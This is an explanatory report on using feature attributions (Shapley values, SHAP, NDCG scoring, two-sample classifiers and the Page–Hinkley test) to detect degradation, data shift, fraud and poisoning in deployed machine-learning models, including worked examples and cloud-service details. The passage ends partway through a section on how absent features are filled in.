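# Monitoring feature attributions to detect model degradation and attack

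## What are feature attributions, and why monitor them?

A machine-learning model turns input features into a prediction. A bank's credit model, for instance, takes an applicant's income, debts and payment history and returns a probability of default. A feature attribution is a number that measures how much one input feature contributed to one prediction. Companies use attributions to explain individual decisions and to debug models. Some also run an attribution monitor, a system that keeps computing attributions while the model is in service, compares them with those from an earlier period, and flags a large difference as a warning that the model is degrading or under attack.

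### The missing outcomes

The simplest way to check a deployed model is to compare its predictions with what happened afterwards. US bank supervisors call this outcomes analysis. The Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies describe it in their joint *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), alongside ongoing monitoring, which means regular checks on whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change.

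Comparing predictions with outcomes is easy for some models, such as Google Maps, which has the true travel time as soon as a trip ends. It is harder for card fraud, because the bank can presume that an undisputed payment was legitimate only after the window for disputing it has closed. The lecture notes *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (Huyen, 2022) give a typical window of one to three months. In clinical prediction the wait can take years, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026), which calls the interval between a decision and its outcome the blind period.

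Some outcomes never arrive. A lender learns whether the people it accepted repaid their loans but learns nothing about the people it refused, so the outcomes it collects are a biased sample, as Mougan Navarro (2025) points out in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*. Acting on a prediction can also make it impossible to check. A bank that blocks a suspicious payment may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found 15 that report missing or late outcomes as an obstacle and eight that address part of the problem.

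Meanwhile the model keeps returning answers. Ordinary software monitoring catches crashes and timeouts, but it doesn't catch a wrong probability of default, which is returned as quickly and in the same format as a right one. Huyen describes a company that bought a model to forecast how much of each grocery item it would need the following week. The model worked well at launch. A year later it was overestimating demand for some items, which expired on the shelves, and underestimating demand for others, so the company lost sales. Staff corrected the forecasts by hand until the forecasts were too bad to use. A failing fraud model can be harder to notice than spoiled groceries, because it can let fraudulent payments through for a whole dispute window before anyone has the data to show it.

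Practitioners call the true outcomes labels, and a monitoring method is label-free if it works without them. Taly and Sato (2021), in *Monitoring feature attributions*, write that engineers at Google fall back on the model's inputs and predictions, which they can observe immediately. Attributions add no new observations, since they are calculated from the inputs and the model, but they are promising because they can show how the inputs and the model interact.

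### What can change when the model does not

A deployed model is usually fixed between updates, so the same input always produces the same output, but the data it receives changes. A monitor therefore needs reference data, the examples that define normal behaviour, to compare with the live data. The reference may be the training set, a validation set held back from training, or data from an early period of normal service.

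Here *x* denotes the inputs and *y* the outcome. The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the textbook Dive into Deep Learning distinguishes three ways live data can differ from the reference.

- Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(*x*), while the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(*y*|*x*), stays the same. A model that learned to tell cats from dogs on photographs now receives cartoons. A cat is still a cat, but the pictures look different.
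- Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, P(*y*), while the inputs that go with each outcome, P(*x*|*y*), stay the same. A disease becomes more widespread, and its symptoms remain what they were.
- Concept shift is a change in the relation P(*y*|*x*) itself. The same soft drink goes by different names in different parts of the United States, so a model that learned the right word in one region gives the wrong one in another.

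*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025) uses "covariate shift" only for changes in how features vary together, beyond any change in single features. This report uses the term more broadly, to include changes in single features. The paper's "explanation shift" is what this report calls attribution shift, a change in the distribution of attributions between reference and live data.

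These shifts differ in how easily they can be detected before labels arrive. Solozobov classifies covariate shift as visible in the inputs, label shift as partly visible, and concept shift as detectable only from outcomes. An extreme case in Dive into Deep Learning shows why outcomes are needed. If people started calling all cats dogs and all dogs cats tomorrow, while the stream of pictures stayed the same, the model would be wrong every time it used to be right, and no one could detect the change from the pictures alone.

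Solozobov ran a more realistic version on about 590,000 card transactions, injecting artificial shifts and withholding the labels for simulated periods of 30 to 180 days. A combination of label-free indicators detected the covariate shift in every monitoring window but missed the concept shift that left the inputs unchanged. Attributions were not among the indicators, but they could not have detected that shift either, because an attribution depends on the input and the model, and neither had changed. Mougan and colleagues concede that their own method has the same limit, since a pure concept shift does not change the model's behaviour and can be detected only with labelled data.

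### The Shapley value

Most of the monitors in the research literature use attributions that rest on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a total among the people who produced it. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Let *v*(*S*) be the profit when the set *S* of employees turns up. To find what employee *i* deserves, take every group *S* that lacks *i*, see how much the profit rises when *i* joins, and average those increases:

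$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *D* is the full set of *d* employees and |*S*| is the number of people in *S*. If the employees join one at a time, the fraction is a weight equal to the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of *S* join before *i*. The Shapley value is therefore a person's average marginal contribution over all orders.

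When this method is applied to a model, the features take the place of the employees and the model's output takes the place of the profit. A model usually cannot run with some of its inputs missing, so each absent feature needs a substitute value. The simplest choice is the feature's value in a fixed baseline input. Then *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the features in *S* have their actual values and the others have their baseline values.

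A model with two features is small enough to work by hand. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$$

with the baseline (0, 0), where the output is 0. At the input (1, 1) the output is 6. If *x*1 joins first, it raises the output from 0 to 3, and *x*2 then raises it from 3 to 6. If *x*2 joins first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and *x*1 adds the remaining 5. Now let *x*2 fall to 0 while *x*1 stays at 1. The output drops to 3, and *x*1 accounts for all of it in either order.

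| Input | Order of joining | *x*1 adds | *x*2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | *x*1, then *x*2 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | *x*2, then *x*1 | 5 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | **Average (attribution)** | **4** | **2** |
| (1, 0) | *x*1, then *x*2 | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | *x*2, then *x*1 | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | **Average (attribution)** | **3** | **0** |

So the attribution of *x*1 fell from 4 to 3, although *x*1 did not change, because the Shapley value splits the product term, 2*x*1*x*2, equally between the two features. The attributions are 3*x*1 + *x*1*x*2 for *x*1 and *x*2 + *x*1*x*2 for *x*2. When *x*2 goes to zero, *x*1 loses its half of the product. An engineer who received an alert about *x*1 and inspected its source would find nothing wrong there.

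Monitoring relies on two properties of feature attributions. The first is that they sum to the prediction minus the baseline output. In the example, 4 + 2 = 6 − 0. If we add a constant 10 to the model, the prediction at (1, 1) becomes 16 and the baseline output becomes 10, but the attributions are still 4 and 2. (Taly and Sato write that attributions add up to the prediction itself, which is exactly true only when the baseline output is zero.) Mougan and colleagues show that, because of this property, two inputs with different predictions must differ in at least one attribution.

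The other property is that a feature the model ignores gets an attribution of zero. Suppose the data also contain a feature *x*3 that does not appear in *f*. Adding it to any group of features changes nothing, so all its marginal contributions are zero, and so is their average. Its attribution therefore stays at zero however much *x*3 changes in live data. Mougan Navarro notes that this holds if the method fills in absent features without regard to the present ones, as here, but can fail if it infers the absent values from the present ones.

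Attributions can depend on arbitrary choices that affect the baseline. Chen and colleagues give the example of explaining a prediction for a man, using an all-zeros baseline and a linear model with height, weight and gender as features. If the data record "male" as 0, gender gets an attribution of 0. If they record it as 1, and the model is adjusted to give identical predictions, gender gets −10. The model treats the man the same way in both cases, and the attribution changes only because zero has a different meaning. For reasons like this, practitioners commonly average over many baselines drawn from the reference data, so the starting point is the average prediction instead of the prediction for one arbitrary input. The reference data then serve as both the baseline for each attribution and the standard of comparison for live data. An operator who replaces the reference data between two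 measurements can therefore shift the attributions even if nothing else changes.

Computing the formula exactly means evaluating the model on every subset of features, and thirty features already have more than a billion subsets. Practical tools take shortcuts, and four names recur:

- SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, is a family of methods that compute or estimate Shapley values for a model's predictions, spreading the gap between the average prediction and the actual one over the features.
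- TreeSHAP is a fast version for models built from decision trees.
- Integrated gradients, a method for neural networks and other models with smooth outputs, adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight line from the baseline to the input, and in the two-feature example it gives the same 4 and 2.
- LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs in the neighbourhood of one input and uses the coefficients as attributions.

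Lundberg and Lee proved that, once the treatment of absent features is fixed, only the Shapley value meets three conditions: the attributions account for the whole prediction, an absent feature gets zero attribution, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. LIME with its usual settings breaks at least one of these conditions, so a conclusion about monitoring that depends on the sum of the attributions may not hold for LIME.

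### From one prediction to a population

The attributions 4 and 2 belong to one prediction. A monitor has thousands or millions of such pairs and must compare populations of them. The most common summary is global importance, the average size of a feature's attribution over many predictions, usually the mean absolute value. Taly and Sato say Google's commercial monitoring service uses this measure. It is conveniently in the same units as the prediction, so a change of 0.1 in a feature's importance to a fraud score corresponds to 0.1 on the score's scale.

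Suppose every input in the reference data is (1, 1), and in the live data *x*2 is 0 half the time. The global importance of *x*1 falls from 4 to 3.5 and that of *x*2 from 2 to 1. A monitor would compare (4, 2) with (3.5, 1) and raise an alarm if some measure of the distance between them exceeded a threshold.

Taking absolute values before averaging keeps large positive and negative contributions from cancelling. If a feature adds 4 to half of the predictions and subtracts 4 from the rest, its plain average is zero but its global importance is 4, which better describes its effect on every prediction. But absolute values also hide changes of sign. If a feature that used to add 4 to every prediction began to subtract 4 instead, its global importance would stay the same, though the model's output would have changed drastically. Monitors that compare whole distributions of attributions can detect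 this change, but they require a more complicated statistic.

### Decay and attack

The labels needed to measure a model's accuracy can arrive weeks or months after its predictions. If attributions change soon after something goes wrong, an operator could act before accuracy figures exist. Taly and Sato present attribution monitoring as a proxy for model quality before labels arrive. It also has an advantage over monitoring the inputs directly, because a change in a feature that the model barely uses should have little effect on the attributions.

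But attributions can't show whether a prediction is correct. In the two-feature example, when *x*2 fell to 0, the prediction went from 6 to 3 and the attributions from (4, 2) to (3, 0). If *x*2 really had become 0, then 3 may be correct. If *x*2 was still 1 and a broken data feed replaced it with 0, then 3 is an error. The attributions are identical in both cases, and only a label can show whether the prediction is right. (One can attribute the model's error instead of its prediction, but that requires labels too.) How often the changes that move attributions also harm accuracy is therefore an empirical question, and operators have had little evidence to answer it. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, and nine report one in live production.

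Solozobov describes fraudsters who adapt their methods while keeping the statistical profile of legitimate transactions, so that checks on the inputs pass. Attributions might still reveal some of these attacks, because keeping each feature normal on its own is easier than keeping every combination normal. Suppose the reference data for the two-feature model consist of (0, 0) and (1, 1) in equal numbers, and an attacker sends (1, 0) and (0, 1) in equal numbers. Each feature is still 1 half the time, but the attribution of *x*1, which used to be 0 or 4, is now 0 or 3. If the attacker also reproduced the combinations, the attributions would not change, for the same reason that they don't change under pure concept shift.

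Other attackers tamper with the training data, which is known as poisoning, and wait for the operator to train a new model on it. This changes the model itself, so its attributions can differ from the old model's even on identical inputs. To see the difference, the operator needs attributions from a model trained before the attack.

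## How does an attribution monitor work?

An attribution monitor is a scheduled job. It takes a batch of recent predictions, computes attributions for them, reduces the attributions to a few numbers, compares them with the same numbers for the reference data, and sends an alert if they differ by more than a threshold. Some of the choices made in setting up these steps determine which changes the monitor can detect at all.

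### From live predictions to a summary

The operator starts by choosing reference data. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* describes two options on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. If the operator has the training data, the monitor can compare live data with it. Otherwise, the monitor compares live data with earlier live data. In an example from Google Cloud's *Set up model monitoring*, the monitor compares the last 24 hours with the same period a week earlier, so differences between weekdays and weekends don't trigger alerts.

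However, a reference that moves forward in time can hide a slow change. Suppose a feature's importance falls by 0.01 a week and the alert threshold is 0.05. A week-on-week comparison would never trigger an alert, even after the importance had fallen by 0.2 over twenty weeks. A comparison with a fixed reference would trigger one in the sixth week.

The monitor also needs a record of live predictions. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2021), which describes the monitoring service of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, reports that recording inputs and outputs changed processor and memory use by less than 1%. Explaining every prediction takes much more computation, so operators often explain only a sample. A small sample may contain almost none of the cases that matter. If a bank processes 100,000 payments a day and one in 1,000 is fraudulent, a 1% sample will contain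 about one of the day's 100 fraudulent payments.

A classification model returns a score for each class, and each score has its own attributions, so the designer must decide which class to explain. Taly and Sato recommend explaining the class the model predicts, usually the one with the highest score. They also consider it reasonable to always explain one particular class, such as "fraud" in a payment model, if later steps use that class's score.

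The choice of which class to explain matters most for predictions near the boundary between classes. In a model with two classes whose probabilities add up to one, the attributions for "legitimate" are the attributions for "fraud" with the signs reversed. If the probability of fraud falls from 0.51 to 0.49, a monitor that explains the highest-scoring class switches from explaining "fraud" to explaining "legitimate", and every sign flips even though the model's output has barely changed. Averages of absolute values stay almost the same, but a method that uses signed attributions would register a large shift.

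Most of the computation in an attribution monitor goes into calculating the attributions. Google's sampled Shapley method estimates Shapley values by adding features in a few random orders instead of every possible order. Each order takes about as many model evaluations as there are features. With 30 features and ten orders, one explanation takes about 300 evaluations, so explaining 10,000 predictions a day takes about three million. Averaging over 100 baselines instead of one would multiply that by 100.

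Google's sample code uses only two orders. More orders make the estimates more precise, but Google Cloud's *Feature attributions for classification and regression* warns that adding them could change the attributions dramatically. An operator should therefore use the same settings for the reference data and the live data, or the monitor may report a shift caused by the difference in settings.

The type of model also affects how much computation attributions take. On a model made of decision trees, Mougan and colleagues found LIME much slower than TreeSHAP because LIME fits a new linear model for every prediction. Amazon's monitor uses KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that evaluates the model on many subsets of the features and works with any type of model.

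The monitor then summarises the attributions over a time window. Vertex AI's default window is 24 hours and its minimum is one hour, while Amazon's service processes data in hourly batches. A short window can reveal a change sooner, but it contains fewer predictions, so the average varies more by chance. If a feature's absolute attributions have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of their average is 0.1 for 100 independent predictions and 0.01 for 10,000. Google's documentation recommends longer windows to avoid alerts caused by small samples.

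Attributions are additive, so the monitor can also sum them over related features before summarising. Google's example is a credit model in which "grade", "sub_grade" and "purpose" all describe the type of loan. A single total is easier to follow than three numbers, but if one feature's contribution rises by as much as another's falls, the total won't change.

### Comparing the size of attributions

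Vertex AI's method compares each feature's global importance in the two sets of data. For feature *j*, with *n* live predictions and *m* reference predictions, the difference is

$$\Delta_j = \left|\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in \text{live}} |\phi_j(x)| \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x \in \text{reference}} |\phi_j(x)| \;\right|$$

and the monitor sends an alert if Δ*j* exceeds the threshold for that feature. In the earlier two-feature example, global importance went from (4, 2) to (3.5, 1), so the differences are 0.5 and 1. With a threshold of 0.8 for both features, the operator would receive an alert about *x*2 only.

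The method is simple, and the alert identifies a feature. Taly and Sato mention other options, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Such tests can detect sign changes that are lost when using absolute values.

Since global importance is in the units of the prediction, the threshold has to suit the scale of the model's output. Google's documentation gives 0.3 as the default threshold for changes in the distribution of an input feature. If an operator used 0.3 for attributions to a fraud probability, a feature's average contribution would have to change by more than 30 percentage points to trigger an alert. The sample code for attributions sets a general threshold of 0.0003 and a stricter one of 0.0001 for one feature, but these are illustrations for a small flower-classification model, not general recommendations.

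An alert arrives by email or another notification channel, and an engineer then has to find the cause. Google's documentation lists the common causes as changes in the data source, in how software logs the data, or in the mix of users, and updates to another model that supplies one of the features.

### Comparing the order of features

Amazon's SageMaker Clarify compares the rankings of feature attributions instead of their sizes. It uses normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a score that search engineers use to judge whether the most relevant results come first. Nigenda and colleagues wanted a measure that responds to changes in rank, and more strongly when the feature that moves was important in training.

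Let *a*(*f*) be the importance of feature *f* in the training data. Let *f*1, …, *f*m be the features in order of their importance in training, and *f*′1, …, *f*′m the same features in order of their importance in live data. Then

$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{a(f'_i)}{\log_2(i+1)}}{\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{a(f_i)}{\log_2(i+1)}}$$

The divisor is 1 for the first place, about 1.585 for the second and 2 for the third, so a feature counts for less the lower it ranks. If the order hasn't changed, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal and the score is 1. The AWS service raises an alert when the score is below 0.90, according to *Feature attribution drift for models in production*.

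Suppose features A, B and C have importances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in training. The denominator is 0.5 + 0.3/1.585 + 0.2/2 = 0.789. If A and B swap places in live data, the numerator is 0.3 + 0.5/1.585 + 0.2/2 = 0.715, and the score is 0.906. The table shows other cases, with the largest Δ*j* from Google's method for comparison.

| Live importances of A, B, C | Largest Δ*j* | NDCG | Alert below 0.90? |
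|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (no change) | 0 | 1 | No |
| 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 (all doubled) | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| 0.31, 0.3, 0.2 (A much weaker) | 0.19 | 1 | No |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 (A and B swapped) | 0.2 | 0.906 | No |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 (order reversed) | 0.3 | 0.810 | Yes |

The formula uses the live importances only to sort the features, so the score stays at 1 if all of them double, or if the importance of A falls from 0.5 to 0.31, because A still comes first. Even when A and B swap places, the score stays just above the threshold. The score also fails to detect a case described by Mougan and colleagues, in which two features of a linear model rise by the same amount and the attributions of both can shift while their order stays the same.

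How far the score can fall also depends on how unequal the importances were in training. AWS gives the example of a college admissions model with training importances of 0.70 for test scores, 0.50 for grades and 0.05 for class rank. When live data reverse this order, the score is 0.69. If the training importances had been 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, the same reversal would give 0.98 and no alert. This is partly sensible, since the order of three nearly equal features means little, but it makes the 0.90 threshold strict for some models and lenient for others. Nigenda and colleagues tested settings for their service's bias alarms on census data, but report no such test of the 0.90 threshold.

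SageMaker calculates one score for each class, using all the features together, so its alert does not name a feature. The alert's wording can also mislead. AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations* gives an example message in which drift of 0.76 "exceeds threshold 0.9", although 0.76 is below 0.9 and a low score indicates a problem. According to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Feature Drift Analysis*, the service publishes the importance of each feature separately, so an operator can check which feature's importance changed. The operator can also set alarms on these values to detect changes in size that the NDCG score misses.

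### Training a classifier to find the difference

Averages and rankings both discard most of the information in the attributions. Mougan and colleagues keep the whole list of attributions for each prediction and train a two-sample classifier to tell reference predictions from live ones. Their detector works as follows:

1. Set aside validation data that the model did not see in training, and compute the attributions for each example. These are the reference data. Mougan and colleagues avoid the training examples themselves because the model may have overfitted to them.
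2. Compute the attributions for the live data with the same model.
3. Give every reference example the label 0 and every live example the label 1, and combine them. These labels record only where an example came from, so the method needs no true outcomes.
4. Split the combined data at random into two halves. Train a classifier on one half to predict the label from the attributions.
5. Compute the classifier's AUC on the other half. An AUC near 0.5 means that the classifier can't tell the two sets apart, and a higher AUC means that the attributions differ.

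In the two-feature example, every reference prediction has attributions (4, 2). Half of the live predictions have the same attributions, and the other half have (3, 0). A classifier can recognise (3, 0) as live but can only guess about (4, 2). If we pick a random live prediction and a random reference prediction, half the time the live one is (3, 0) and the classifier ranks the pair correctly. Otherwise the two are identical, which counts as half a success, so the AUC is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. NDCG for the same data is 1, since *x*1 is still the more important feature.

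If a fraction *p* of live data has changed and the classifier recognises all of it, the AUC is (1 + *p*)/2. The AUC therefore rises little when the change affects few predictions. An attack that makes up 1% of traffic would raise it only to 0.505, even if every attack looked completely different from normal data. With 1,000 reference and 1,000 live examples in the test half, chance alone moves the AUC by about 0.013, so the operator needs to know how much it varies when nothing has changed. Mougan and colleagues estimate this by running the detector on held-out data from the same source as the reference.

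The kind of classifier also matters. Mougan and colleagues mostly use logistic regression, which is quick to train and gives each feature a coefficient that indicates how its attributions differ between the two sets. In the example above, only *x*2 changed in the data, but both attributions fell, so both features would typically get negative coefficients.

But logistic regression can only separate data with a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions). In the earlier attack example, the reference attributions were (0, 0) and (4, 2), while the attacker's inputs had (3, 0) and (0, 1). No straight line can separate the first pair from the second, though a decision tree can do so perfectly. Mougan and colleagues tested the detector against several alternatives and found that the choice of classifier affected how much shift the detector registered.

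### Adding up small changes

All three methods test each window separately, so a small change that lasts for weeks may never cross the threshold. A sequential detector adds up the evidence across windows. The Page–Hinkley test, which comes from industrial quality control, is the best known in the literature on concept shift. Page proposed it in 1954 and Hinkley studied it further in 1971, according to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025).

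The test takes a series of numbers, such as a feature's global importance on each day. Let *u*t be the number for day *t* and *ū*t the average of all the numbers so far. The test keeps a running sum

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + (u_t - \bar{u}_t - \delta)$$

and raises an alarm when the sum has risen by more than λ above its lowest point:

$$S_t - \min_{j \le t} S_j > \lambda$$

The tolerance δ stops small fluctuations from adding up. While the series is stable, *u*t stays close to the average, so the sum falls by about δ a day and keeps reaching new lows. If *u*t rises by more than δ and stays there, the sum begins to climb.

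Suppose a feature's importance rises from 0.30 to 0.33 and stays there. A monitor that alerts only on changes of at least 0.05 would miss this increase. If the average is fixed at 0.30, with δ = 0.01 and a threshold of λ = 0.10, the Page–Hinkley sum grows by 0.02 a day and crosses the threshold on the sixth day. If the test instead uses a running average and has only ten earlier days of data, the new values raise the average, so the sum grows more slowly and crosses the threshold on the tenth day. With a running average, a longer stable period before the change therefore leads to faster detection.

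This version detects only increases, but a fall in attribution is at least as important because it may mean that a useful feature has stopped arriving. *Drift-Aware RL-based Wavelet Denoising for Network-Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses a second sum with the signs reversed to detect decreases. It also allows a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, which multiplies the previous sum at each step so that old evidence fades. Forgetting can prevent detection, however. In the example above, with the average fixed at 0.30 and a factor of 0.7, the sum would approach the threshold but never cross it.

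The main trade-off, according to *NOMAD* (2025), is that a smaller λ detects a change sooner but gives more false alarms. The right value depends on how much the series normally varies, and *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* finds little or no discussion of this in the literature on concept shift. A λ of 0.10 may suit a feature whose importance varies by 0.005 from day to day but produce constant alarms for one that varies by 0.05.

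Whether the test needs labels depends on the data it runs on. *NOMAD* applies it to forecasting errors, which require the true outcomes. *From XAI to MLOps* (2024) notes that it can also run on the input features without waiting for outcomes, and the same is true of attributions to predictions.

### Models that keep learning

The methods above assume that the model stays fixed while the data change. Some models instead keep learning from new labelled examples after deployment, so the same input can receive different attributions at different times. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2022), in *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams*, trained such a model on data from 315 people taking an IQ test. The tasks came in four blocks, and the task's ID number had a stronger negative attribution in the later, harder blocks.

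Attributions can reveal a pure concept shift only if the model keeps learning. As the model adapts to the new relation between inputs and outcomes, its attributions change. The model needs labels to learn this relation, so the monitor depends on labels even if it never uses them directly.

It is also harder to tell why the attributions have changed, since the cause may be the data, the model or both. An operator can separate the two by keeping old versions of the model and a fixed set of inputs. If the old and new versions give different attributions for the same inputs and baseline, the model has changed. If the old version gives different attributions for old and new data, the data have changed.

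In 2018 Demšar and Bosnić proposed computing attributions at regular intervals and treating dissimilarity between them as a sign of concept shift. Doing this for many inputs after every update takes a lot of computation. Haug and colleagues avoid most of it by using the rule that an input's attributions sum to its prediction minus the baseline output. If that difference changes, at least one of the attributions must have changed, and checking the difference requires only the prediction and the baseline output.

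Attributions can change even when the prediction doesn't. Suppose an update changes a model from 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ to *x*₁ + 3*x*₂. With an all-zeros baseline, the prediction for (1, 1) is 4 both times, but the attributions go from (3, 1) to (1, 3). Checking only the prediction for (1, 1) would miss the change, although checking the prediction for (1, 0) would find it.

Their system, CDLEEDS, groups similar inputs together and keeps up to 200 recent differences for each group. It then compares the older half with the newer half using a t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages. To see how much computation this saves, Haug and colleagues followed 100 inputs in each of four data sets and recomputed SHAP values only when the system detected a change nearby or moved the input to another group. This cut recalculations by 56% to 96%. The attributions differed from the exact ones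 by 0.10 to 0.45 on average, while the largest attributions in two of the data sets reached 17.5 and −24.

CDLEEDS can also use a moving average of recent inputs as the baseline. This keeps explanations relevant to current conditions but can cause a monitor to miss gradual change. For example, if a model returns 3*x*₁ and *x*₁ rises slowly from 1 to 2, the prediction doubles from 3 to 6, but the attribution stays close to zero as long as the baseline keeps pace.

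Another approach updates global importance slightly with each new example. *iSAGE* (2023) does this for SAGE, a method that uses Shapley values to divide a model's predictive performance among its features. SAGE is a form of loss attribution, so it needs labels. Ordinary SAGE gives wrong results if the model or the data change during the calculation, and repeating it continually on a stream soon requires too much computation. *iSAGE* compares its incremental method with a simpler one that reruns SAGE on a sliding window of recent data.

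### What the cloud services offer now

Amazon closed SageMaker Model Monitor to new customers on July 30, 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS does not plan to add features. The cloud consultancy Classmethod (2026) lists the same date for SageMaker Clarify, which computes the attributions. As a replacement, AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends open-source tools that compare the distributions of input features and, once labels arrive, measure accuracy. The page lists attribution monitoring among the functions the replacement supports, but its instructions cover only data quality, model quality and bias.

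Google still offers attribution monitoring on its platform, now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* describes an older version that is generally available and a newer one, in preview, that can monitor SHAP values. The newer version works only with tabular models and can't monitor attributions for models that run outside Google's platform.

Google's attribution monitoring relies on a separate service, Vertex Explainable AI, to compute the attributions. Google Cloud deprecated that service on March 16, 2026 and will shut it down on March 16, 2027. It suggests the open-source SHAP and LIME libraries as alternatives, but an operator who switches to them will have to set up the sampling, comparisons and alerts separately.

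## What can attributions show that inputs and predictions do not?

When the model and the reference data stay fixed, a feature attribution is a function of the input, so identical inputs get identical attributions. If the live inputs have the same distribution as the reference inputs, the attributions must have the same distribution too. An attribution shift therefore can't occur without a shift in the inputs, and attributions contain no information that the inputs lack. (Methods that sample feature orders at random give slightly different values each time, but this only adds noise.)

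The attributions likewise determine the prediction, which is their sum plus the baseline output, so predictions contain no information that the attributions lack. A two-sample classifier that receives the inputs could calculate the attributions, and one that receives the attributions could calculate the predictions. The best possible classifier on inputs is therefore at least as good as the best one on attributions, which is at least as good as the best one on predictions.

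Real monitors perform much worse than the best possible classifier. They apply simple tests to limited samples, and many of the input changes they find have little effect on the model's output. Attributions may help because they weight each change by how much it affects that output. Suppose a model returns 10*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂, and both features have a standard deviation of 1. If the average of *x*₁ rises by 0.1 and the average of *x*₂ rises by 5, an input monitor will report a far larger shift in *x*₂. The average attributions rise by 1 for *x*₁ and 0.5 for *x*₂, so an attribution monitor ranks the shift in *x*₁ first.

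Taly and Sato also point out that a single measure of change works for every type of feature when monitoring attributions, because attributions are all numbers in the same units. Monitoring inputs requires different measures for numbers, categories and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text or an image).

### Ignored features and cancelling shifts

Mougan and colleagues tested these ideas on synthetic data, where they controlled what changed. In one experiment they drew three independent features from normal distributions and set the outcome to *x*₁*x*₂ plus a little noise, so *x*₃ had no effect on it. They trained gradient-boosted trees, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and then added 1 to every live value of *x*₃. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected the change in *x*₃ but found no difference in the attributions. A monitor that tested each input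 feature would have raised a false alarm.

The predictions didn't change either, however. An operator who monitored only the predictions would have avoided the same false alarm without computing any attributions.

In another experiment, the model returns *x*₁ + *x*₂. In the reference data, *x*₁ lies between 0 and 1 and *x*₂ between 1 and 2, and in the live data the ranges are swapped. The predictions keep the same distribution because the rise in *x*₁ cancels the fall in *x*₂. The average attribution of *x*₁ goes from 0 to 1 and that of *x*₂ from 0 to −1, and the test detected both changes. But the shift is just as clear in the inputs, since the live values of *x*₁ don't overlap with the reference values.

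So attributions outperform inputs in one experiment and predictions in the other, but they don't outperform both in either. Comparing the two experiments makes their contribution clearer. In both, the inputs change and the predictions don't, so an operator who monitored only inputs and predictions couldn't tell the two cases apart. Attributions distinguish a change that the model ignores from two changes whose effects on the predictions happen to cancel.

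Whether a cancelling shift deserves an alarm is debatable. Mougan and colleagues count it as a change in the model's behaviour that prediction monitors miss, while Taly and Sato consider it a possible false positive because the predictions barely move. In the example above, the outcome is also *x*₁ + *x*₂, so the model's accuracy does not change.

An alarm makes more sense when the operator cares how the model reaches its predictions. Mougan Navarro uses the same property to test for fairness, comparing attributions across social groups instead of time periods. Two groups can receive the same distribution of scores for different reasons. The thesis proves that if attributions are statistically independent of group membership, then predictions are too, but the converse doesn't hold.

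### A changed correlation

Input monitors often test one feature at a time, which can't reveal a change in how features vary together. Mougan and colleagues drew 50,000 examples from each of two distributions of a pair of features. The features were uncorrelated in the reference data and had a correlation of 0.2 in the live data, but each feature's own distribution stayed the same. The outcome was again *x*₁*x*₂ plus noise, and the model was again gradient-boosted trees.

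The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60 for the two input features, which are consistent with no change. It gave p-values of 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁵³ and 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴⁸ for the two attributions.

If the model has learned *x*₁*x*₂ exactly, each feature gets half of the product, *x*₁*x*₂/2, because both features average zero, as in the earlier two-feature example. The product averages 0 in the reference data and 0.2 in the live data, so each feature's average attribution rises from 0 to 0.1.

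In this idealised case each attribution is half the prediction, so the same test on the predictions would find the same difference. An operator could also measure the correlation directly. In 50,000 uncorrelated pairs it varies by about 0.0045 by chance, so a value of 0.2 would be unmistakable. The p-values are also tiny largely because there are so many examples. They imply that the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is about 0.08, which would give a p-value of about 0.03 with 500 examples in each set.

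### Two ways to fill in an absent feature

The attributions changed in that experiment because the model multiplies the two features. In a linear model, which only adds them, the result depends on how the attribution method fills in absent features. There are two main choices:

- **Interventional** Shapley values (also called marginal) average over all reference values of the absent features, whatever values the present features have: *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*x*S, *X*rest)].
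- **Conditional** Shapley values (also called observational) average only over values that occur together with those of the present features: *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*X*) | *X*S = *x*S].

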